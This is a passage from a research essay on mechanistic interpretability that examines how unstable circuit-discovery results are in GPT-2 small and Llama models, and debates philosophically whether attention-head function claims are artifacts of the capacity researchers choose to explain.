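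Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a search then keeps or drops each edge depending on whether its average score passes a cut-off. A tiny change in the data can therefore add or remove edges with scores near the cut-off.

### New samples and new wordings

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG, the refinement of EAP, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed), generating new datasets from the same source, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different runs.

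| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
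| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average of all tested | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have a paraphrase result, the bootstrap average is about 0.43, so the gap between the bootstrap and paraphrase results is wider than the gap between the published averages. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement means little, because that circuit has only one edge with the default settings.

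Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than rewording them does. Bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample, and note that the bootstrap circuits also match the model worst. But for Llama on IOI, the match was already poor before any resampling. The circuit's prediction differs from the model's on 65% of prompts in the original dataset, 66% after bootstrapping, and only 15% with fresh datasets. The researchers used both a ready-made dataset and a generator for IOI, so the original and fresh prompts may differ in a way that makes it harder to find a circuit for the original ones. If so, the bootstrap column reflects a difficult dataset as well as sampling noise.

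Wu and colleagues cite the study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrases can lead to dramatically different circuits, which seems hard to reconcile with its average overlap of 0.799. That overlap also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' own finding that circuits depend on the template, but both results could hold for several reasons. Wu and colleagues found their sharpest clusters in subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. They also found a circuit for each prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset, and that average can stay much the same even if individual prompts use different edges. The overlap also fell as low as 0.64, for Llama on greater-than.

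Circuit size also affects these comparisons. With the default settings, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 20 edges, so two circuits of that size with an overlap near 0.89 differ by only one or two edges. The template-dependent circuits that Wu and colleagues compared on the same task had thousands of edges, so the top edges could stay stable while many lower-ranked edges changed.

Even smaller changes can affect which circuit a search finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran the edge-deleting algorithm ACDC, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, and got substantially different circuits. For EAP, which has no random step, the paper varied only the names in the IOI sentences and found that the results depended on them.

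### When a low overlap is misleading

Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI. The default method, EAP-IG with blended inputs, summed scores and activations from the corrupted prompt, gives a circuit of seven edges. The number of shared edges is calculated from the published circuit sizes and overlaps.

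| Change from the default | Edges in the circuit | Overlap with the default | Default edges it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 7 | 0.400 | 4 of 7 |
| Blend activations instead of inputs | 117 | 0.042 | 5 of 7 |
| Combine scores by their median | 11 | 0.385 | 5 of 7 |
| Replace activations with an average | 5 | 0.714 | 5 of 7 |
| Replace them with an average for each position | 8 | 0.500 | 5 of 7 |
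| Use only the clean and corrupted endpoints | 448 | 0.016 | 7 of 7 |

The circuit with the lowest overlap contains all 7 edges of the default circuit. Its Jaccard score is only 0.016 (7/448) because it has 441 other edges. This pair shows that the settings affect how many edges the search returns, but not that the two searches found unrelated mechanisms.

In other cases the circuits do have little in common. For the Instruct version of Llama on IOI, Méloux and colleagues' reference circuit has six edges. Four of the other settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that share only two edges with it, and a fifth gave a nine-edge circuit that shares only one. In GPT-2 small, blending activations gave a five-edge circuit that shares only one edge with the 20-edge reference circuit. The two circuits' predictions differ from the full model's on 10% and 11% of prompts.

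The errors hardly seem to depend on which edges are selected, so equal errors like these may not show that very different circuits can do the same job. For Llama Instruct on IOI, all five settings that fill in the rest of the model from corrupted prompts have an error of 69%, whichever edges they select. Using averages instead raises the error to 72%, and using an average for each position raises it to 82%. On greater-than, the same five settings all have an error of 20%, and averaging by position raises it to 41%. Most likely, these circuits are too small to influence the output much, so the output depends mainly on what replaces the rest of the model. Scoring a circuit with no edges would be a simple check.

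The selection rule makes such small circuits likely. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more only until a path connects the input to the output, whether or not the circuit can do the task. Makou and colleagues saw a similar weakness on their copying task, where EAP-IG circuits as large as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million parameters.

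Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small when they varied all the analysis choices together, including the resampling, scoring method, ablation and pruning rule. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and only four appeared in more than 80%. The circuits were more consistent in which edges they left out, since over 98% of the model's edges appeared in none of them.

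The strength of added noise also affects the circuits found. Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's token embeddings with noise at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally gave circuits that matched the model less well and overlapped less with each other. Above 0.5, the overlap rose again, but the circuits performed poorly. A search can therefore return the same bad circuit repeatedly, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a circuit. They suggest a strength of about 0.2 as a stress test for GPT-2 small, because it exposes instability without ruining performance.

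### A grid of 15,840 specifications

In August 2026, a researcher working alone published a much larger test on GPT-2 small and IOI, following a plan registered before the main run. The test crosses seven choices, including the metric, ablation, corruption and random seed, to give 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Every option comes from a published implementation.

The study tests whether two competent analysts could use the same tool on the same model and report different findings. It is motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Circuits are one possible source of evidence for that documentation. The study therefore uses a fixed program to convert each circuit into a short structured statement, including the band of layers the circuit occupies and whether it is small or large. Using a program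 removes variation in how people would describe the same circuit.

Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. Among these, the median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The researcher calls this percentage the flip rate. If N specifications produce statements and n_c of them produce statement c, it is

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The sum counts the pairs that agree. Suppose four of ten analysts choose statement A, three choose B and three choose C. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, six agree on A, three on B and three on C. The other 33 disagree, so the flip rate is 33/45, or 73.3%. The study's results are similar, with the most common statement accounting for 41.1% of the specifications.

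Most pairs in the grid differ in several settings at once, so a flip rate of 73% doesn't mean that changing one setting has a 73% chance of changing the statement. The rate also depends on how detailed the statements are. Two circuits of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the boundary between "small" and "large", and finer categories would add more boundaries.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

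A rule fixed in advance determined the circuit size for each specification, and size was not one of the seven choices. Sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The researcher broke down the flip rate by size, comparing only circuits with the same number of edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% |
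| 200 | 199 | 51% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% |

Six in ten specifications have either 10 edges or 10,000, the two extremes. In nearly four fifths of all pairs, the circuits differ in size, and these pairs account for about 92% of the disagreements (calculated from the table). Because the statement includes size, many of these disagreements consist of one analyst reporting a small circuit and another a large one.

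The study reports that holding circuit size fixed and leaving it out of the statement reduces the flip rate to 27.1%. This figure combines two very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges always lead to the same statement, probably because a circuit with a third of the model's edges includes edges in almost every layer. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, which matter most because a person might hope to understand them, pairs of equal size still disagree about 45% of the time.

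Size also explains much of the 4% median overlap. Two circuits can't overlap by more than the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, so a circuit of 10 edges overlaps by at most 0.1% with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Based on the numbers in the table, size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less in about 47% of pairs. The median would therefore be close to 4% even if every small circuit were part of every larger one, so the low median is poor evidence that the searches found separate mechanisms.

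### Which choice matters most

Fixing the metric reduces the flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single choice in the grid. The ranking is different for circuit size, where the ablation and the corruption together account for 78.8% of the variance.

The two rankings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A choice can change which layers a statement names without changing the number of edges much, and a large change in the number of edges may leave the statement unchanged, as it does between 5,000 and 10,000 edges. The calculations also differ, since the first fixes one choice while six others vary, and the second adds up the influence of two choices.

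Both rankings are uncertain because 52.3% of the specifications dropped out, leaving some metrics much better represented than others. Fixing the metric therefore also changes the mix of other settings in each comparison, and a grid with equal numbers of specifications for every metric might give a higher or lower flip rate. One of the seven search objectives in the software's documentation failed to run at all on IOI, the software's own standard example. The researcher did not repair failures after seeing the results, which avoids selective fixes but leaves the imbalance in place.

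The measured flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although the researcher describes it as one because the software lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. New specifications would raise the rate only if they added disagreement, and the rate would fall if most of them led to the most common statement.

More fundamentally, the grid combines two kinds of disagreement. Analysts who use different metrics may be explaining different capacities, in which case both can be right. Analysts who use the same metric, ablation and corruption but different seeds are trying to explain the same thing, so a disagreement between them is a fault of the method. The remaining 59.4% after fixing the metric still mixes the two, because the ablation and the corruption continue to vary. The distinction matters a great deal for deciding whether a head's function is a fact about the model, but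 it may not matter much for legal documentation, since a regulator would receive conflicting statements in either case.

### Right and wrong answers

The researcher also compared how these circuits behave in pairs, recording whether each circuit got each prompt right or wrong and using agreement measures from Makou and colleagues' work on word frequency. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts.

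Two circuits can agree often by chance if both are usually right, so the researcher also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015, and between 0.016 and 0.047 when only circuits of the same size were compared, so the prompts one circuit gets wrong are almost no help in predicting which prompts another gets wrong.

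The researcher takes this as an answer to Makou and colleagues, who argued that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. The researcher argues that functionally interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts.

The result shows that the circuits don't behave identically on every prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that they compute different things. The full model ranks the right name above the wrong one on over 99% of IOI prompts, so nearly all of the errors come from isolating the circuit and replacing the activations in the rest of the model. Two circuits could use the same method to choose a name and still fail on different prompts because they are missing different minor edges, or because different replacement activations push them towards different wrong answers.

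Kappa is hard to interpret when accuracy is very low or very high. The least accurate group of circuits is right 51% of the time, about what guessing between two names would achieve. One would expect circuits that barely do the task to make unrelated errors, and those errors don't show how a working circuit does it. Where accuracy reaches 95%, there are few errors to compare. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and make their five mistakes on different prompts. They agree on the 90 prompts that both get right, slightly below the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05 despite this high agreement.

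A useful baseline would be the kappa between circuits found with the same specification but different seeds. If that were also close to zero, the low overall value would mostly reflect noise in the search or the test. If it were high, the different settings would be the likelier cause. Even a high kappa would not show that two circuits use the same mechanism, since different mechanisms can fail on the same hard prompts. Swapping activations between the circuits partway through the computation would test this more directly.

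The researcher also predicted that the statements would vary more than the circuits' behaviour. The pooled figures support this, with a flip rate of 73.2% for the statements and disagreement on 39.7% of prompts for behaviour. When circuit size is held fixed, the gap falls below the planned threshold at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six, behaviour varies more than the statements. The researcher reports this breakdown and attributes the pooled result to circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges.

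These results all come from one model and one task. The researcher has preregistered a smaller grid of 924 cells on Pythia-160M, with three seeds instead of five, and defined what would count as a failure to replicate. None of it had run when the August paper appeared, so neither the 73.2% figure nor the kappa result has been confirmed independently or on a second model.

### Keeping only the edges that survive

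If a circuit changes with the settings, one response is to run the search many times and keep what recurs. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for graphs whose nodes are learned features instead of heads. The method prunes one graph with several combinations of thresholds for nodes and edges, and records how often each edge survives:

s(e) = (number of prunings that keep edge e) / (total number of prunings)

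The consensus circuit contains only the edges with s(e) = 1. If each stricter setting kept only a subset of what a looser one keeps, the consensus would just be the strictest circuit. To avoid this, Parekh pairs strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and vice versa.

With nine combinations, two prunings of the same graph overlapped by an average of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B, although the prompt, metric and edge scores were fixed. The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that at least one pruning kept. To test the consensus on 20 prompts, Parekh patched its features with their activations from a prompt that has a different answer. The average shift towards that answer was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for every feature that appeared in at least one pruning. The prompts were short factual questions,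 so it is unclear how well the method would work on longer tasks.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces instability in image classifiers by letting the method leave a component undecided. When a method must keep exactly 100 components and the 100th and 101st have almost equal scores, a new random seed may change which one is kept. The certified version includes a component only if its probability of selection is above a threshold. Across 100 ImageNet classes, circuits from different seeds had an average overlap of 0.973. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may also come from having to either include or exclude borderline edges.

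But a consensus can exclude important parts of the mechanism. If two paths do the same job, and some searches keep only the first while others keep only the second, a strict consensus will omit both. Consensus also works best when the searches test for the same thing, as they do when only the seed or the pruning threshold changes. Zhang and Nanda's six searches for the IOI heads varied the metric and the corruption, and a strict consensus of the six would omit every name mover and keep head 10.7, which makes "Mary" less likely.

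## Whether function claims are artifacts of the chosen capacity

Head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's score on IOI but helps the model predict ordinary text. Results like this can make a head's function look like something that researchers bring to the network instead of something they find there. Cummins's definition and the IOI experiments together suggest an argument for that view:

1. A part has a causal-role function only relative to some capacity of the system that contains it.
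2. The metric, the corrupted inputs and the prompts fix that capacity.
3. Nothing in the network singles out one capacity as the one to explain.
4. The part's function is therefore an artifact of the researcher's choice.

One could reject the argument from the outset by adopting a different account of function. On the etiological account, which Huneman (2013) examines in *Weak Realism in the Etiological Theory of Functions*, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. The heart's function is to pump blood regardless of what anyone wants to explain, and supporters of the account consider such functions as objective as mass. On Cummins's account, by contrast, changing the system under analysis can change the function. Some philosophers complain that his account is too permissive, because any effect that interests a research community could count as a function.

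The etiological account is hard to apply to language models because they have no evolutionary history. Training is the nearest equivalent, so the account gives researchers a reason to treat reducing the training loss as the privileged capacity.

### Relative claims can be objective

A claim about a component's function depends on which capacity the researcher chooses to explain, but that does not make the claim an artifact of the choice. Once the capacity is specified, other researchers can check the claim, even if they chose a different capacity for their own work. Similarly, the distance to Paris depends on the starting point, but someone who measures it from Berlin can still check a measurement made from Lyon.

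Causal-role functions are relative in a similar way. A researcher chooses which capacity to explain, but that choice doesn't settle whether a head can copy names or whether copying helps explain the capacity. Cummins holds that ascribing a function to a part also ascribes a disposition to it, meaning that the part would behave in a certain way in the right circumstances. Such a claim can be false whichever capacity the researcher chooses, as it would be if someone claimed that head 10.7 raises the logit of the word it attends to.

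In *Functions and Mechanisms*, Craver (2013) accepts that functions are relative but still treats claims about them as testable. He calls his account "ineliminably perspectival" because it depends on an observer's decision about what matters in a system. He argues that the causal structure of the world has no purposes, and that people impose functions on it when they single out some behaviour as worth explaining.

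His main example is the neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Textbooks give six criteria. The sending cell has to make the chemical, store it where signals leave the cell, and release enough of it when the cell fires. Applying the chemical artificially has to reproduce its natural effect, drugs that mimic or block it have to work as expected, and something has to remove it afterwards. Some accepted neurotransmitters, such as glutamate, fail one or more of the criteria. But a chemical that failed all of them wouldn't become a neurotransmitter just because a researcher was interested in communication between cells.

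These criteria require more than evidence that the chemical makes a difference. Craver compares describing a neurotransmitter only by its local effects to saying that a spark plug's function is to make sparks, without mentioning the engine. His earlier paper, *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, combined Cummins's account with one in which a part's function depends on how it is organised with other parts in space and time.

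By this standard, a large patching effect is only part of the case for calling head 9.9 a name mover. Wang and colleagues also showed where the head attends, that it copies other names too, and how the S-inhibition heads influence it. The attention and copying measurements don't depend on whether a researcher chooses logit difference or KL divergence as the metric.

The first three premises therefore don't establish the conclusion. They imply that researchers choose which function claims to investigate, but not that researchers make those claims true.

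### Context and perspective

Neuroscientists face a related problem, because one part of the brain can be involved in many tasks. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses contextualism, the view that a brain part's function depends on context, and cites Klein and Burnston among its defenders. Mace objects that contextualists have no satisfying account of how researchers ascribe functions, other than by stipulation. Klein later went further, proposing to reduce functions to causal roles. Mace replies that functions are more than causal roles because they concern what a part or its activity is for. Mace adds that researchers use function claims to guide their search for the parts involved in a task.

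Contextualism differs from Craver's perspectivalism in what makes a component's function vary. Head 5.5 helps continue a repeated sequence in one text and helps locate the first "John" in another. Contextualism describes this case well, because later heads use the head's output differently in the two texts. On a single IOI sentence, head 10.7 hinders the preference for "Mary" but is necessary for reproducing the model's exact probabilities. The head does the same thing in both cases, and only the researcher's question differs, as perspectivalism would predict.

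Contextualists can answer Mace's objection more easily for language models than for brains, because a researcher can specify the context completely by publishing the prompts, the replacement activations and the metric. Anyone with the same model can then repeat the experiment.

If researchers followed Klein, they would publish the effects of each intervention and drop labels such as "name mover". This would prevent some overclaiming, but it would also discard the label's implied prediction that the head will copy names in sentences nobody has tested. However, labels carry a risk. Mace, citing Hardcastle and Stewart, notes that researchers' presumption that the amygdala processes fear guides how they interpret experiments on it. Researchers make a similar presumption when they judge a search algorithm by whether it recovers the published IOI circuit.

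### Choices that do not define a capacity

The second premise is partly right, because a full description of the capacity studied in an IOI experiment should include the metric, the prompts and the corruption.

But circuits also change with choices that are not part of the capacity being explained. If the capacity is GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John", these choices include whether to use a gradient approximation, whether an algorithm visits the heads in ascending order, and whether to set the cut-off at two standard deviations. If edge attribution patching, a gradient approximation, disagrees with the exact effects of ablation, the approximation is wrong.

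The choice of prompts belongs partly to the capacity and partly to the method. Deciding to study sentences that name the subject first helps define the capacity, but choosing which 50 of those sentences to use is part of the method. When a circuit changes because of the estimator, the cut-off or the sample, researchers can't defend the change by saying they studied a different capacity.

Changing the metric doesn't always change the capacity being studied. Probability and log probability always agree on which of two runs makes "Mary" more likely, so on a single prompt they measure the same thing. When probability hides a negative head, it is a worse measure of the same capacity.

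The replacement activation is harder to classify. Replacing activations with zeros and resampling them gave two different, correct circuits for the compiled model because the two methods removed different information. But Li and Janson found that zeros also do a lot of damage by giving later components false information, which is an error whichever capacity is under study. A researcher can try to separate this damage from the effect of removing information by comparing several replacements that remove the same information. If the results still differ, the damage is probably the cause.

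The flip rate in the grid of 15,840 specifications only weakly supports the argument that function claims are artifacts of the chosen capacity, because it combines flips caused by changing the question with flips caused by errors in method.

### Candidates for a privileged capacity

The premise that nothing in the network singles out one capacity conflicts with a common view of interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the internal steps from input to output. If they are right, researchers are looking for an explanation that already exists in the network. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires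 the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations.

However, they define this target for a distribution of inputs that someone has to choose. They also argue that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that defining precision also requires a metric. Their view therefore explains how the network's internal steps can show that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't determine which behaviour to explain.

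Testing components on ordinary text has an advantage over testing them on IOI, because nobody designed the sentences to bring out a particular mechanism. But researchers still have to decide which text is ordinary. Text like the training data is a natural choice for GPT-2 small, but code may be a better choice for a model that people use mainly to write code. Researchers also have to choose a metric, and for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, that choice changed how much of the head's effect copy suppression could explain.

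A broad average can also hide a rare ability. Suppose a head reduces the loss by 2 on one token in 100,000 and does nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.00002, so most searches would delete it, even if some useful task depended on it. Explaining how a model predicts all text would also require an account of nearly everything in the model, so in practice researchers would have to break that capacity into smaller ones and choose among them.

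Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and a researcher's later interests can't change how that happened. An attention head's function might then be whatever effect made training preserve it. But the training history often doesn't identify one precise effect. Huneman describes the same difficulty in biology. An animal that escapes a lion by running at 60 miles per hour can be described as running, as running at that speed, or as escaping a lion, and all three descriptions may go with the same fitness.

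Huneman argues that selection alone can't decide between such descriptions. Biologists also have to choose a method, such as comparing species or considering what would have happened in other circumstances, and different methods may assign different functions to the same trait. He concludes that broad functions are objective, but that their finer details depend partly on what the biologist wants to explain.

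Head 10.7 raises a similar problem. Suppressing a copied word, restraining an overconfident prediction and correcting an earlier head may change the output in the same way on much of the training text. They would then reduce the loss equally, so we could not tell from the loss alone which of them training favoured.

Cummins gives another reason not to tie function to selection. If flying stopped helping pigeons maintain their species, he argues, biologists would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly. Similarly, a head that copied names would still function as a name mover in a setting where copying names increased the loss. Models trained in several stages with different objectives also have no single loss on which to base claims about function.

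Wu and colleagues propose using the model to define tasks, by grouping prompts according to the circuits they engage. But a researcher has to supply a corrupted prompt and the answers to compare before finding any of those circuits.

Researchers have good reasons to study each of these capacities. Training loss is useful for studying how a head came to exist, and text from actual use is useful for predicting what the model will do. But these reasons depend on what a researcher wants to know, so the third premise holds in a weaker form, in which the network constrains the answers but people decide which questions matter.

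### One capacity, several explanations

Researchers who agree on the capacity may still disagree about what each part does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four binary inputs and two descriptions of the same system. Both descriptions use XNOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

- In one description, B₁ records whether the first two inputs match and B₂ records whether the last two match. The output is the XNOR of B₁ and B₂.
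- In the other, D₁ also records whether the first two inputs match, but D₂ already holds the final answer. The output copies D₂.

The two descriptions always give the same output, and each can be translated exactly into the other. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, every variable in both descriptions equals 1 except the last two inputs. Setting B₁ to 0 while holding B₂ fixed changes the output to 0, but setting D₁ to 0 while holding D₂ fixed leaves it at 1. B₁ and D₁ record the same fact about the inputs, but the two interventions have different effects because they hold different variables fixed.

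Geiger and colleagues use the example to show that one system can be divided into different variables, depending on which interventions count as basic. They also warn that loose rules for matching a system to a computation may allow too many claims about what the system's parts represent. A transformer's architecture divides it into heads and MLPs, and nobody designed that division to suit IOI. Researchers who study learned features divide the model differently.

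Multiple explanations can remain even when the parts are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when the two inputs differ.

1. They listed every possible circuit and ran each one on its own, with the rest of the network removed.
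2. They kept the circuits that always gave the right answer.
3. They tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working from the input to the output and keeping every interpretation that fitted the activations.

They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

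Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was not significant beyond four gates.

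They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Each of these works when attached to all the earlier layers, so the full network must have at least 3,209 such circuits.

In another of their XOR networks, a single neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Its activation falls as more inputs are 1, and the interpretation depends on where the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1.

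| Inputs | Activation | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One of them 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cut-off, the neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. With the higher cut-off, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both are 0. Both descriptions fit because the neuron distinguishes three cases, while a logic gate has only two possible outputs. On Cummins's account, the neuron could function as a NAND gate relative to one analysis and as a NOR gate relative to another. We could cover both descriptions by saying that the neuron indicates how many inputs are 1.

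The totals probably exaggerate the number of serious alternatives. The circuit that contains this neuron has 24 interpretations, but they give its neurons only six different sets of values on the actual inputs. Interpretations that share a set of values differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of inputs that never occurs, and an intervention that forced this combination might rule some of them out. The list of perfect circuits can also include several that differ only by an idle part, because adding such a part to a perfect circuit leaves it perfect.

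But six sets still remain, and all of them fit the activations step by step, so even explanatory faithfulness would not clearly favour one. The researchers fixed the behaviour and the criteria in advance, so the disagreement can't come from different questions either. If several explanations meet those criteria and a researcher publishes only one, the published functions are artifacts of that selection. Functions can be relative to a capacity without being artifacts in this way.

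One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model's behaviour, even if it is not the only one. Another is to prefer the circuit with the fewest parts, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter causal tests, which would also require researchers to justify leaving parts out. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for IOI has a similar purpose.

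There may also be no test that can narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They acknowledge that their networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

### Robustness as a criterion

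Agreement across metrics can favor the wrong components, so a head that shows up under every metric does not necessarily have a real function, and the functions of less consistent heads are not necessarily artifacts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives some support to relying on consistency. It recommends that researchers validate an explanation by many criteria and argues that properties such as invariance make it more trustworthy.

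Removing GPT-2 small's first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference on IOI. Removing it would probably disrupt most other tasks too, under most metrics, because every later layer can use its output. The layer would then count as one of the most robust components in the model, but this would reveal very little about how the model chooses between names.

Suppose removing the first MLP lowers the score by 95% on both IOI and arithmetic, while removing a name mover lowers it by 30% on IOI and 1% on arithmetic. The MLP has the larger and more consistent effect, but the name mover is more informative about IOI because its effect is largely specific to that task. The MLP still has a function relative to each task. However, finding the components that distinguish one capacity from another requires a control task as well as several metrics.

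Requiring agreement across metrics can also exclude a component that does one job well. An attention head may matter for preferring "Mary" to "John" and for nothing else, just as a worker on Cummins's assembly line does only one task.

Robustness is a better test when the capacity stays the same. A circuit should then stay the same under a new random seed, a fresh sample of similar prompts or a more accurate estimator. If it doesn't, the problem lies with the method. When the metric or the contrast changes the capacity, researchers should not always expect a stable result. For example, if head 10.7 suppresses copied words, its effect should change sign depending on whether copying gives the right answer, and seeing that pattern supports the claim about its function.

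Mace similarly recommends that neuroscientists vary their experiments more, because standardised experiments are easier to compare between laboratories but can be too simple to distinguish between possible functions. In Mace's example, researchers gave mice shocks in one place while reactivating cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that had been active when the mice explored another place. The mice later froze with fear in the place they had explored, although they had never received a shock there. The researchers concluded that the cells store a memory of that place.

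According to Mace, at least six functions fit this kind of result. For instance, the cells might store the memory or index a memory stored elsewhere, which are incompatible functions. Mace also points out that researchers' interests and earlier work limit which possibilities they test. Researchers can therefore run a careful experiment and choose correctly among the functions they tested, but still miss the right one because it wasn't included.

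Bernier and colleagues (2017) inhibited the dentate gyrus in mice that had learned to fear a place, and the mice still seemed to remember it. They then changed the comparison by letting some mice explore a similar but harmless place beforehand. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, these mice froze less in the dangerous place, while mice that had not explored the harmless place beforehand froze more than the controls when put in it. Both groups seemed to confuse the two places, which suggests that the dentate gyrus helps mice tell similar places apart when they remember.

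Changing the corrupted prompt can narrow down a head's function in the same way. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" should change a head's output if the head detects which name is repeated, but not if it detects only that a name is repeated.
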